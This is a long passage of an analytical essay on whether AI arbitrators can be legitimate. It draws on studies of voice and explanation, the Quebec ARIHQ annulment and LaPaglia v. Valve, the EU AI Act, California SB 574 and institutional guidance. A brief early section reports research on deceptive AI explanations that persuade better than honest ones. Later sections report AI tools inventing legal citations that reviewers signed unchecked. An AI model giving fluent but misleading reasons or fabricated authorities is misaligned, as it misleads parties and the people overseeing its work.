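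The other reason is that people read more carefully when they have something to lose. The idea of the empty explanation comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people agreed to small requests even when the reason offered was meaningless. When the request was larger, only a real reason helped. A contractor facing a $40,000 award will probably read it closely, and will show it to its lawyer if it has one.

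Careful reading offers less protection against reasons that are specific, fluent and wrong. A language model can cite the right email by date and quote the contract, then draw a conclusion that neither supports. A 2024 paper on this danger is titled *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. An AI arbitrator's reasons can have the same effect even if it doesn't intend to deceive. If it writes equally persuasive reasons for right and wrong awards, reading them won't help the contractor tell whether its own award is right.

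### Reasons as a way to catch mistakes

A defender of open reasoning can reply that the main purpose of giving reasons is to make mistakes easier to find, not to comfort the loser. Suppose the AI's draft relies on the email of 3 March as an order for extra work. The human arbitrator opens the email, sees that the site manager only asked for a price, and corrects the draft. If the draft had said only that the contractor owed $40,000, the arbitrator would have had to work through the whole file to find the mistake. The correction improves the award whether or not it reassures the contractor, so reasons can increase an AI arbitrator's warranted legitimacy even if they don't increase its perceived legitimacy.

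Experiments on people who work with AI support this view less than one might expect. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people were right 63% of the time on their own and the AI was right 75%. Explaining the AI's predictions didn't help people judge when to trust it, nor did it make their joint decisions more accurate.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers asked 48 Americans without special expertise to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from real criminal records. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The researchers made up both the recommendations and the charts, so neither helped predict whether a candidate would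 reoffend.

On average, a participant's accuracy for Black and White candidates differed by 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with a recommendation and 11.1 with the chart as well. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance produces larger differences when there are fewer decisions. Someone who was right 60% of the time for both groups would show an average difference of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The larger number of decisions could therefore account for most of the improvement, although Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort their results.

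Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and they made the system harder to use. The study therefore provides little evidence that explanations help a reviewer notice a wrong recommendation.

Reviewing an award may be easier than reviewing a prediction, because the reader can check the award's reasons against the case file. If the award says what an email says, for example, the reader can look up the email. A chart of the factors behind a forecast gives the reader nothing to look up. To measure how much this helps, researchers could plant mistakes in draft awards, give some arbitrators the full reasons with page references and others only the result, and count how many mistakes each group catches in the same time.

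The contractor has a stronger motive than any reviewer to find a mistake in the reasons. But in the AAA's service, the contractor first reads the reasons after the award is final, and a court won't set the award aside because the arbitrator misread an email. If both sides could read the draft and had, say, five days to send the arbitrator a short list of factual errors, there would still be time to change the result when the contractor pointed out that the email of 3 March only asked for a price.

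## The view that being heard earns acceptance

On this view, people can accept losing a dispute if they have put their case to someone who considered it. If both sides had five days to comment on a draft award, the arbitrator would probably catch more mistakes, but the contractor might value the chance to comment even if the award stayed the same.

There are two accounts of why voice matters. The instrumental account is that speaking can change the result. The contractor wants to point out that its site manager had no authority to order extra work because this might save it $40,000. On the expressive account, voice matters because it shows respect. Chen and colleagues explain that a chance to speak acknowledges people's agency and their membership in a community, so people may value it even when it has little effect on the decision.

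These accounts set different requirements for an AI arbitrator. If voice is only a way to influence the award, the AI needs to understand an argument and change its conclusion when the argument is good. If voice is a sign of respect, who is listening may also matter, because it is not obvious that software can respect anyone.

### Speaking when it is too late

In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment that distinguished between the two accounts. Some participants could speak before a decision, some only after it, and some not at all. Voice raised fairness judgments even when it came too late to change anything, according to the summary in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). On a purely instrumental account, speaking after the decision should have no more effect than silence, because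 it cannot influence the outcome. The paper also cites a 1977 experiment in which Robert Folger found that voice reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve the outcome.

Speaking up can also make a procedure seem less fair to people who have little influence. Chen and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones that found this effect and distinguished actually speaking from having an opportunity to speak. The effect may arise because speaking takes effort. A contractor that spends a weekend assembling emails and then receives an award that mentions none of them has more to resent than one that submitted nothing.

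These findings are compatible if people care whether they are taken seriously. According to Chen and colleagues, voice conveys respect only when people feel heard and do not regard their participation as a sham. Being denied a voice also bothers people more when they expect to have one, so parties who agreed to a decision on documents may not miss a hearing much. But if the AAA invites them to comment on a summary, they will expect their comments to count, and ignoring those comments could be worse than never asking for them.

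Even a sincere hearing may not make a party satisfied with the result. Brockner and Wiesenfeld report that fair procedures matter more for people's opinion of the institution, while satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result seems fair. A contractor that felt heard might be willing to use the AAA again and still resent paying the $40,000.

### Fuller and Waldron on taking part

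Some philosophers of law think participation is part of what makes a decision a judgment, regardless of how it affects people's feelings. Lon Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that adjudication lets the affected party take part in a distinctive way, by "presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in his favor", whereas an election lets a voter take part by voting. He concluded that whatever "destroys the meaning of that participation destroys the integrity of adjudication itself".

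Fuller's claim challenges the view that accuracy is enough. If a device could tell with certainty whether the site manager ordered the extra work, without reading anything from either side, it would be more accurate than any human arbitrator, but it would not be adjudicating in Fuller's sense. Many subcontractors would still be glad to have it. On a pure question of fact, a party's argument is useful mainly because nobody has such a device.

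Most disputes also involve questions that the device could not answer. If the contractor says that "extra work" in the subcontract does not cover repairs to the subcontractor's own mistakes, it is interpreting the contract rather than supplying a missing fact. Jeremy Waldron considers such interpretation central to the rule of law. He thinks people should be able to interpret the law, relate its abstract demands to their own circumstances and have a neutral forum evaluate their arguments. In his account, law respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

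Waldron is describing how law governs people, so his argument is weaker for some arbitrations than for others. Two companies that give up a hearing to save money have already used their own judgment about how to settle the dispute, so a short procedure shows them little disrespect. His argument is stronger for a customer who clicked past the arbitration clause, because a court will still enforce the award.

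### Whether only a person can hear someone

Fuller's account does not rule out a machine by definition. Chen and colleagues conclude from it that automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms to the extent that machines cannot respond to reasons. An arbitrator responds to reasons if a good argument can change the decision and a bad one cannot. Researchers can test particular systems for this, as they could test people. A machine that passed would give the contractor's argument the role that Fuller thought it should have.

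The law professor Eugene Volokh proposes a different test. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), as Horton describes it, Volokh asks readers to imagine a program whose opinions persuade a panel of experts as well as an average judge's do. He thinks such a program should replace human judges, since it would also be faster and cheaper. But a program that wrote excellent opinions from the contract and the emails while ignoring everything the parties argued might pass Volokh's test, though it would fail Fuller's.

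Some also object that only a person can hear someone. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a machine could produce perfect Chinese without knowing what any of it meant. On this view, an AI arbitrator that answers the contractor's argument point by point still has not understood it, so nobody has heard the contractor. Chen and colleagues remark that this supposed difference between human and artificial minds seems to rest on little more than philosophical intuition. The expressive account gives the objection a firmer basis. If being heard means that another member of the community recognizes you as someone whose view counts, a machine may be unable to provide that recognition however well it reasons.

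One reply is that the respect can come from the people who designed the procedure. Using a scanner to count votes does not show voters less respect, because their equal standing comes from the rule that every vote counts, which the scanner only applies. An arbitral institution could likewise show respect by requiring its AI to answer every serious argument. The comparison is imperfect because an arbitrator has to evaluate arguments, while a scanner only counts votes. Someone who believes that evaluation requires understanding, and that machines have none, will not accept the reply.

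When a human arbitrator spends an afternoon listening to the contractor, the time is itself some evidence of respect, because the arbitrator could have spent it on something else. Software can produce a considerate paragraph in seconds, whether or not the argument affected its decision. But the same speed lets it read all 400 pages of exhibits, which a busy arbitrator with a small fee might skim. A party that mainly wants its evidence read could be better off with the machine.

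A human arbitrator may also be open to kinds of argument that a machine rejects. Horton cites a survey, reported by the law professor Soia Mentschikoff in 1961, in which nearly 90% of arbitrators believed they could ignore legal rules to reach a more just decision. A subcontractor facing bankruptcy might sway such an arbitrator by telling its story, even where the contract makes the bankruptcy irrelevant. The legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman worry that AI judges would overlook emotional and equitable considerations, leaving less room for values such as mercy.

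### How people react to a machine that listens

People often treat computers as social beings even when they know they aren't. Studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that people rate a computer more favorably when that same computer asks for the rating, and that they prefer computers that flatter them. This helps explain why participants in the robot court experiments gave an algorithm credit for holding a hearing.

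A hearing seems to raise an algorithm's fairness rating, though possibly by less than it raises a human's. In the first experiment, a hearing raised the human's rating by 0.47 points and the algorithm's by 0.13. In the second, the increases were 0.36 and 0.23. The gap between human and algorithm is not statistically significant in either experiment alone. An average weighted toward the larger experiment puts the gap at about 0.17 points, which is on the border of significance.

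In the same research, a hearing raised fairness ratings, yet beliefs about voice accounted for only 2% of the human-AI fairness gap. The 2% doesn't show that voice is unimportant, because the two results measure different things. The increase in ratings measures how much fairer a procedure looks with a hearing than without one. The 2% is the share of the human-AI gap that arises because people think the algorithm gives John less of a voice.

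Voice can matter a good deal to perceived fairness and still explain almost none of the gap between human and algorithm ratings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra point of perceived voice adds 0.2 points to a procedure's fairness rating. A hearing that raises perceived voice by 1.5 points would then add 0.3 points to either decision-maker's rating. If replacing the human with an algorithm lowers perceived voice by only 0.06 points, that loss of voice would lower the fairness rating by 0.012 points, which is 2% of a gap of about 0.6.

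The 2% also covers only part of being heard. The researchers asked separately about thoroughness and about understanding John's perspective, and both accounted for much more of the gap. Someone who doubted that the algorithm took in what John told it would probably express that doubt in answering those questions. People may therefore doubt that a machine will take in what they say even if they believe it will let them speak.

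*Can Computers Be Fair?* (Sela, 2018) compared disputants' experiences of procedural justice in online mediation and arbitration run by either software or a human. Yalcin and colleagues noted that people viewed the software negatively only when it was the arbitrator, so they were not simply objecting to telling their story to a machine. If the software misunderstands a party in mediation, the party loses little because it can refuse the outcome, whereas in arbitration it has to accept the outcome.

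### What job seekers want from an AI that rejects them

If people want a voice only because it can correct mistakes, they should want it more when the decision-maker makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction in June 2026 with 1,919 Americans who were looking for work. Each participant saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent audit for bias. Because the features vary independently, this design, called a conjoint experiment, can estimate how much each one contributes to people's choices.

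| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Appeal to a human after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
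| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

The appeal provides the clearest test of the instrumental account. Its value hardly changed with the system's error rate. It was 15.0 points at the lowest error rate, and the estimated change between the lowest and highest rates was 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.2. If the instrumental account were right, an appeal should be worth more when the system makes more errors. For example, if appeals rescued half of the qualified applicants who were wrongly rejected, they would save 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at a 10% error rate and 15 in every 100 at a 30% error rate, so an appeal should be worth about three times as much with the worse system.

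Wang and colleagues conclude that the results do not support a simple error-correction account and are consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. They also acknowledge other explanations, since participants learned that an appeal was available but not how well it worked, and may have doubted that an employer with a terrible screening system would run a good appeal process.

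People may also have used a simpler method than either account assumes. When comparing two systems on six features, they might just count the attractive ones, without working out that an appeal is more useful when errors are common. The value people placed on the explanation, the human evaluation from the start and the bias audit barely changed with the error rate either, which is what counting would produce. A better test would tell people how often appeals succeed. If they still wanted an appeal that almost never changed the result, that would be much stronger evidence for the expressive account.

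The job seekers preferred a human decision-maker more strongly than they preferred any procedural right, which suggests that offering an appeal would not be enough to offset their objection to an AI arbitrator. But the experiment offered only appeals to a human, so it cannot show whether people would value another AI's review. Wang and colleagues, however, cite a 2022 study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who conducted it. In a 2023 study of loan decisions, adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair people thought the process was. Supervising a decision is a smaller role than making it, which may explain why the job seekers responded differently.

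Hiring resembles arbitration in some important ways. The participants imagined a decision about themselves, and they chose a procedure without knowing whether they would win or lose, much as companies do when they sign an arbitration clause. They were also more willing to apply to employers that use AI in hiring (3.24 out of 5) than to agree that these employers have the right to decide this way (2.85), so people can agree to a procedure without regarding it as legitimate.

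However, a job applicant has no opponent, so an extra chance to be heard had no drawback in the experiment. In arbitration, it gives the other side the same chance and delays payment to whoever deserves to win. Unlike a rejected applicant, who can apply elsewhere, the contractor cannot take the $40,000 claim to another arbitrator because it dislikes the award. An appeal also comes after the decision, when arbitration offers very little recourse. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what parties want when they choose a procedure than to how they feel once they have lost.

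### Being heard on paper

The subcontractor and the contractor can be heard only through what they write. A human arbitrator who decides on documents usually gives the parties no sign, before the award, of having understood them. The AAA's system does better because the parties can correct the AI's summaries while the case is still open. Their corrections could also affect the result, since the human arbitrator relies on summaries too. If the AI leaves out the contractor's point about the site manager's authority and nobody notices, the arbitrator might give that point little thought.

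An accurate summary shows that the AI registered an argument, but not that the argument played any part in the decision. The contractor could approve a summary that correctly states its argument about authority and then receive an award that never mentions that argument. It would then have good reason to think nobody had listened, even though it had an opportunity to speak.

How easily people can put their case to a system may also matter. *Factors in Fairness and Emotion in Online Case Resolution Systems* (2017) surveyed 209 litigants who had recently used an online system for their cases. Those who found the system easier to use were more likely to view the process as fair. This is only an association, and people who won may have remembered the software more favorably. But a small subcontractor without a lawyer could easily leave its best evidence out of a confusing form, giving it less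 of a voice than the contractor even though both had the same form.

A hearing also lets the arbitrator ask questions, and an AI could do this in writing. Horton cites a description of a Chinese court system, similar to one called Xiaozhi, that asks factual and procedural questions before it generates a judgment. In the $40,000 case, the AI might ask both companies whether anyone in the contractor's office knew the extra work was under way. Each side would see the other's answer and could reply. The parties would learn from the question which point the arbitrator had not settled, while they could still address it. The question might also prompt a party with a weak case to look for evidence it had overlooked, so the arbitrator would have to ask both sides the same questions.

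The award is the last chance to show the losing party that it was heard. A statement that the arbitrator considered all submissions doesn't show this, because it could appear in any award. It would be more useful for the arbitrator to state the contractor's argument in terms the contractor would recognize, and then answer it. For example, the award could say that the subcontract did bar the site manager from approving work above $5,000, but that the contractor's director saw the order on 3 March and let the work continue. The contractor may still think the answer is wrong, but it can see how the arbitrator dealt with its argument.

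## The view that someone must answer for the award

An award can address every argument and still be wrong. Suppose the email of 3 March was about a different building. The contractor will want to know who is responsible for the mistake and how to get it corrected. On this view, people can accept a fallible decision-maker as long as an identifiable person takes responsibility for the decision, has something to lose by being careless, and can correct errors.

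Arbitration gives parties few ways to correct a mistake. Under the Model Law, a party normally has thirty days to ask the arbitrator to fix a slip such as an error in calculation, but neither the arbitrator nor a court weighs the evidence again. Much therefore depends on the arbitrator's sense of responsibility. A human arbitrator signs the award, wants future appointments and has professional duties. If she misreads the email, the contractor can complain to the AAA, refuse her next time and warn other builders about her. A language model has no reputation or income to lose, but the AAA does, so it could answer for its software's awards, for example by paying for a new arbitration. Some lawyers, however, think that only a human being may arbitrate.

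### Whether an arbitrator has to be human

The argument for a human arbitrator is that the same person should decide a case and answer for the decision. Someone who signs an award with reasoning generated by software can repeat the reasons but may never have weighed the evidence. If the contractor asked her to justify the award, it would learn little more than it could from rereading the award.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, cite Aziz Huq among the legal scholars who have discussed how far the law grants a right to a human decision. They point to the principle in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that nobody should be subject to a fully automated decision. Because the article has several exceptions, they suggest that such a right may depend on the context. One exception covers people who explicitly consent, and the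 regulation protects individuals, not companies, so the article would be little help to a contractor that had agreed to an AI arbitrator.

France's requirement of a human arbitrator is stricter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, a French court could annul an award if AI had effectively replaced the arbitrator who signed it.

The American federal arbitration statute does not specify whether an arbitrator must be human. It does not clearly define arbitration either, but legal scholars told Bloomberg Government that Supreme Court decisions describe it as private dispute resolution before a neutral third party, based on a written contract and consent. A defender of AI arbitration can argue that software the parties have agreed to fits this description. An opponent can reply that the statute assumes the arbitrator is someone capable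 of corruption, because it lets courts annul an award if an arbitrator was corrupt or misbehaved. But listing the faults of human arbitrators does not necessarily forbid other kinds, so the wording alone is unlikely to settle the question.

### The Quebec award with invented authorities

The leading case on AI in arbitral awards is *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. On 22 April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled a human arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had delegated part of his job to AI. Mayer Brown describes it as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

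Osman, a company that houses and cares for adults in Montreal, signed two agreements with a public health authority in August 2019, but its first resident did not arrive until July 2022. It claimed about CAD 1,225,000 for the months in between, when it had beds available. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. The agreements allowed 90 days for a written notice of disagreement, but ARIHQ, the association that represents Osman, did not send one until August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

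In his own legal analysis, Jeanniot relied on one scholarly article, three court decisions and one arbitral award, none of which existed. The reference numbers he gave for the court decisions belonged to unrelated cases.

Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the 90-day deadline broke a Quebec rule against shortening limitation periods by contract. Sheehan rejected this argument because a court cannot annul an award for a mistake of law. He added that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar requirement, which gave a building contractor 120 days to notify the project owner of a claim.

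Their second argument succeeded. The parties had agreed that the arbitrator they chose from a list of ten would decide the case himself. Sheehan gave several reasons why an arbitrator may not pass this task to anyone else. The parties pick a particular person for that person's expertise and integrity. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, and the public must be able to trust the process. Writing reasons also tests a decision. According to an earlier judgment that Sheehan quoted, judges often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.

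The health authority objected that nobody had produced expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan found he did not need any, since civil cases are decided on the balance of probabilities. Because every legal source behind the reasoning was fictitious, he concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the outcome. He ordered the parties to select a new arbitrator within 60 days.

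The judgment allows some use of AI. Arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks, translators and help with citations, provided they remain responsible for the drafting. Sheehan wrote that an award is not necessarily invalid merely because it contains wrong references or because the arbitrator used AI as a drafting tool. Courts should weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how much it affected the award. Minimal use of AI, or use on a less significant issue, might lead to a different result.

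Jeanniot later gave a different account to *Global Arbitration Review*, which Mayer Brown quotes. He said that he had drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If so, the software did not make his decision. Invented citations alone cannot show whether it did, so the finding of delegation is weaker than the finding that he failed to check. Even his own account is a problem for the view that someone must answer for the award, because the parties had an identifiable, experienced arbitrator who signed it, and his responsibility for it did not lead him to look up five references.

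The remedy was also limited. Osman won a second arbitration, not the CAD 1,225,000, and the new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again by citing the real Court of Appeal decision. The award would probably have survived if Jeanniot had misread genuine cases. The annulment protected the parties' right to their chosen arbitrator's own work more than their interest in a correct result.

That reasoning would count less against the AAA's service. Osman and ARIHQ had never agreed to AI, whereas parties who opt in to the AAA's system agree to let software draft the award. The argument from party choice then supports using the AI, and the secrecy of deliberations matters less when both sides have agreed to put the file through the software. The argument about writing reasons still applies, because an arbitrator who receives a finished draft loses the chance to discover a mistake while trying to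 write the reasons.

### A challenge that a court never examined

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing party also accused an arbitrator of delegating his job to AI, but had much weaker evidence. John LaPaglia brought a claim against Valve, which runs the Steam video game store, and the AAA arbitrator, Michael Saydah, ruled for Valve. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that Saydah issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas and New Year holidays.

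LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award in April 2025. He alleged that it contained facts not in the record, including a passage about the gaming platform Roblox. He also said that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. LaPaglia had also asked ChatGPT about the award, and it answered that AI had probably written it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) gives this last argument as one reason for doubt. According to Esports Legal News (2025), Valve replied that LaPaglia had no concrete evidence, and that a template or hard work over the holidays could explain the speed of the award.

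The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act does not itself give federal courts jurisdiction. A challenger therefore needs another basis, but LaPaglia's petition raised no federal question, and the amount fell short of the $75,000 threshold for disputes between citizens of different states. The contractor would have the same problem with a $40,000 award and would probably have to go to a state court.

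*LaPaglia* therefore settles nothing about AI, but it shows how hard it can be to prove that an arbitrator relied on it. In Quebec, the invented cases were proof that anyone could check. An arbitrator who copies an AI's analysis with genuine citations leaves no such evidence, and better models will make fewer obvious mistakes. In the United States, even invented citations may not be enough. David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubted one alone would justify annulling an award, because courts there generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

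### What the current rules require

The EU's AI Act treats systems that help decide disputes as high-risk but does not ban AI arbitrators. The law firm Aceris Law quotes the relevant entry, which covers AI that helps courts interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, as well as AI "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 treat arbitration as covered, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act*.

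The obligations for high-risk systems include designing them so that people can oversee them effectively. These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, which would include an AI arbitrator.

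California has gone further. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed the bill that the state Senate had approved in January, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. It also bars them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they tell the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, let them comment.

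The AAA had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, warning that well-meant safeguards could impede innovation (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026)). It has reason to worry, because its AI analyses each issue and drafts the award, and the new section makes no exception for parties who consent. The AAA could argue that the arbitrator delegates nothing, because the parties themselves gave this work to the software. It could also argue that federal arbitration law overrides the ban. No court has yet ruled on either argument.

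An earlier version of the bill would also have required arbitrators to take responsibility for every aspect of an award, whatever AI tools they used. Legislators removed that requirement, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show. The section on arbitrators now states what they may not delegate but sets no penalty for delegating it.

Arbitral institutions have issued their own guidance. *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, compares this guidance and quotes the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), the SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm, the AAA and the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb).

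| Institution | Limit on an arbitrator's use of AI |
|---|---|
| SVAMC, 2024 | AI must not replace the arbitrator's own analysis of facts, law and evidence |
| SCC, 2024 | AI may support the decision, but arbitrators cannot delegate the decision or the reasoning |
| AAA, 2025 | Decisions should reflect the arbitrator's independent evaluation and reasoning |
| CIArb, 2025 | Arbitrators should avoid giving AI any legal analysis, research or interpretation that could influence a decision |

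The AAA's guidance differs from CIArb's more than it seems to. An arbitrator who studies the file and then agrees with an AI's draft could satisfy the AAA's guidance, since her agreement may be independent, but would probably fall short of CIArb's, because the draft could have influenced her. The guidance is not law, although parties can make it binding by writing it into their agreement.

India's Supreme Court has proposed more detailed rules for courts in draft regulations of June 2026, which would place accountability "exclusively" on the human decision-maker. Two Indian lawyers, writing in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, think arbitration should not copy the regulations wholesale. But they say the draft forces arbitration to consider where assistance ends and adjudication begins, a question its own guidelines have answered only in general terms.

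### How people rate a human who works with AI

Experiments suggest that adding a human removes much of the objection to AI. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* found that people rated joint decisions by a human and an AI about the same as decisions by a human alone. But 264 participants is a small sample for showing that two ratings are the same. If the study divided them equally among three groups, it had about a 40% chance of missing a gap as large as the one in the bail experiment.

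Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, who worked at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, tested how much the human has to do. They recruited 1,598 Americans online to read about a police force deciding where to patrol, a school choosing applicants and an immigration service placing refugees. Each decision depended on a forecast, such as how likely an applicant was to graduate.

Each participant read all three stories with the same kind of decision-maker. In one version, a human made the forecast and the decision. In another, an algorithm did both and nobody could override it. A human had the final say in the other two versions, always analysing the case as well as seeing the algorithm's assessment in one, and usually relying on the algorithm with only an occasional separate analysis in the other. Participants rated the procedure's fairness and expected accuracy from 1 to 7 without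 learning the result.

| Decision-maker | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human who always analyses the case, with an algorithm | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Human who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

A human who always did the analysis and also had an algorithm's help scored higher than a human alone, partly because people expected this combination to be more accurate. People can therefore see a mixed procedure as more than a compromise.

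Participants thought the algorithm alone was about as accurate as the human alone, but they rated it the least fair option. Unlike in the bail experiment, then, expected accuracy did not help explain the low rating. The result fits the idea that people want someone to be responsible, but Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not ask about responsibility. Participants might equally have wanted a human who could notice an unusual case.

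The procedure in which a human usually relied on the algorithm scored only 0.05 points below a human alone. The difference was not significant, although the study could have missed a small one. This is the most troubling result for anyone who wants to use fairness ratings as a guide, because people seem to give considerable credit to a human who can intervene, even one who seldom looks at the case.

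Participants noticed the human's effort when the researchers described it, since the two mixed procedures differed by 0.36 points. The parties in an AAA case get no such description. They know a human reviewed the draft, but not how long she spent on the file.

The studies also concern public authorities and courts, where the people affected don't choose the decision-maker. A contractor that picked its arbitrator for her knowledge of building sites might object more strongly if she usually followed the software.

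### When the reviewer approves without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Gleiss Lutz warns that summaries, legal research and suggested wording can steer an arbitrator without her noticing. If the AI's summary in an AAA case describes the email of 3 March as an order, the arbitrator may read the original with that description in mind.

Lawyers provide the clearest evidence that people sign AI's work without checking it. By July 2026 one researcher had documented 1,641 legal decisions involving content that AI had made up, most often citations, as the California Assembly committee reported. Mayer Brown describes several American cases:

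- In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, an appeals court fined both lawyers after finding at least two dozen invented citations.
- In *Hill v. Workday*, a judge sanctioned a supervising partner who had never read the document his associate prepared with AI.
- In *Lexos v. Overstock*, a judge sanctioned all five lawyers on a case after two briefs turned out to contain at least eleven errors.

These lawyers had strong reasons to be careful, because they had signed or supervised documents that an opponent would read and a judge might check, and they risked fines and professional discipline. *Lexos*, which involved five lawyers, suggests that adding signatures does not necessarily help, perhaps because each person assumes another has done the checking. An arbitrator has no opponent reading her draft, so carelessness would be easier to hide.

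The cases show that review can fail, but not how often it does. Nobody counts the documents that lawyers checked properly, and courts mainly discover mistakes that are easy to prove. Noticing that an AI gave too little weight to a site log takes much longer than checking whether a cited case exists, which takes minutes, so a reviewer who skips the quick check is unlikely to do the longer one.

Even a conscientious reviewer may add little accuracy if the AI is good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts reach the wrong result. The reviewer corrects half of those but wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct drafts. That leaves 25 of the AI's mistakes and adds 19 new ones, for a total of 44, so her review prevents only six wrong awards. If a better AI gets only 10 of 1,000 wrong, the same reviewer leaves 5 of its mistakes and adds about 20 new ones, so the parties would receive more correct awards without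 her.

These numbers are invented, and a reviewer who made changes only when she could point to a clear error would do better. But they help separate two reasons for having a human reviewer that people often confuse, which are that she catches the AI's mistakes and that someone should be responsible for the award. As AI improves, the first reason gets weaker, and the case for keeping her depends increasingly on the second. That is an awkward basis for her job if she has no good reason to change the decisions she is responsible for.

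### What would make the review real

A defender of human review can answer that most of these failures involved no review. Jeanniot did not look up the references, and the partner in *Hill* did not read the brief. On this argument, the remedy is to make sure the reviewer does the work, by giving her time, recording what she changes and penalizing her for neglect.

An arbitrator who spends two minutes on each of 400 pages of exhibits needs more than 13 hours. At an assumed $300 an hour, this costs about $4,000, or $2,000 for each side. The subcontractor might otherwise save $2,800 to $3,600 by choosing the AI, so a full reading would use up more than half of the saving unless the AAA's price already includes one.

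In a less demanding method, the arbitrator would read the subcontract, the disputed emails and both sides' arguments, then write down a provisional decision with brief reasons before opening the AI's analysis. If the AI's draft differed from her notes, she would know where to look more closely. This would preserve some of the benefit that Sheehan described in writing reasons and reduce the influence of the AI's summaries, though the AAA would have to change the order in which its arbitrators work.

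Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI. Software could do much of this automatically by logging which exhibits the arbitrator opened, how long she spent on them and what she changed. A log would have shown whether Jeanniot opened any of his sources. But counting changes would be a poor test of diligence, because a good draft needs few and a careless reviewer can make trivial ones. The cases where the arbitrator's provisional decision differed from the AI's, and how she resolved the difference, would be more informative.

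The parties may not be entitled to see such a record, since arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret. An outside auditor could examine a sample of these records in confidence and publish how often each arbitrator opened the key documents or rejected the AI's conclusion. That would not help a contractor whose case was already over, but future parties could see whether the human review they were paying for took place.

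Personal liability is the most difficult of the three. American courts generally protect arbitrators from lawsuits over their decisions, because otherwise a disappointed party could sue after nearly every award. An arbitrator who feared a lawsuit might also favour whichever side could better afford one. A narrower rule could protect the decision and penalise only the failure to review it. An arbitrator who signed without opening the file might lose her fee, pay towards a new arbitration or be removed from the AAA's panel. The lawyers' cases suggest that penalties work badly unless someone is likely to notice the neglect, so this rule would depend on the log.

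California's new law takes a small step towards making arbitrators accountable. The State Bar will run a voluntary certification programme for arbitrators and the firms that provide them, with procedures for investigating complaints about ethical breaches. It may publish the name of anyone it finds to have broken the standards. A firm can avoid this oversight by not seeking certification, although parties could choose another firm for that reason.

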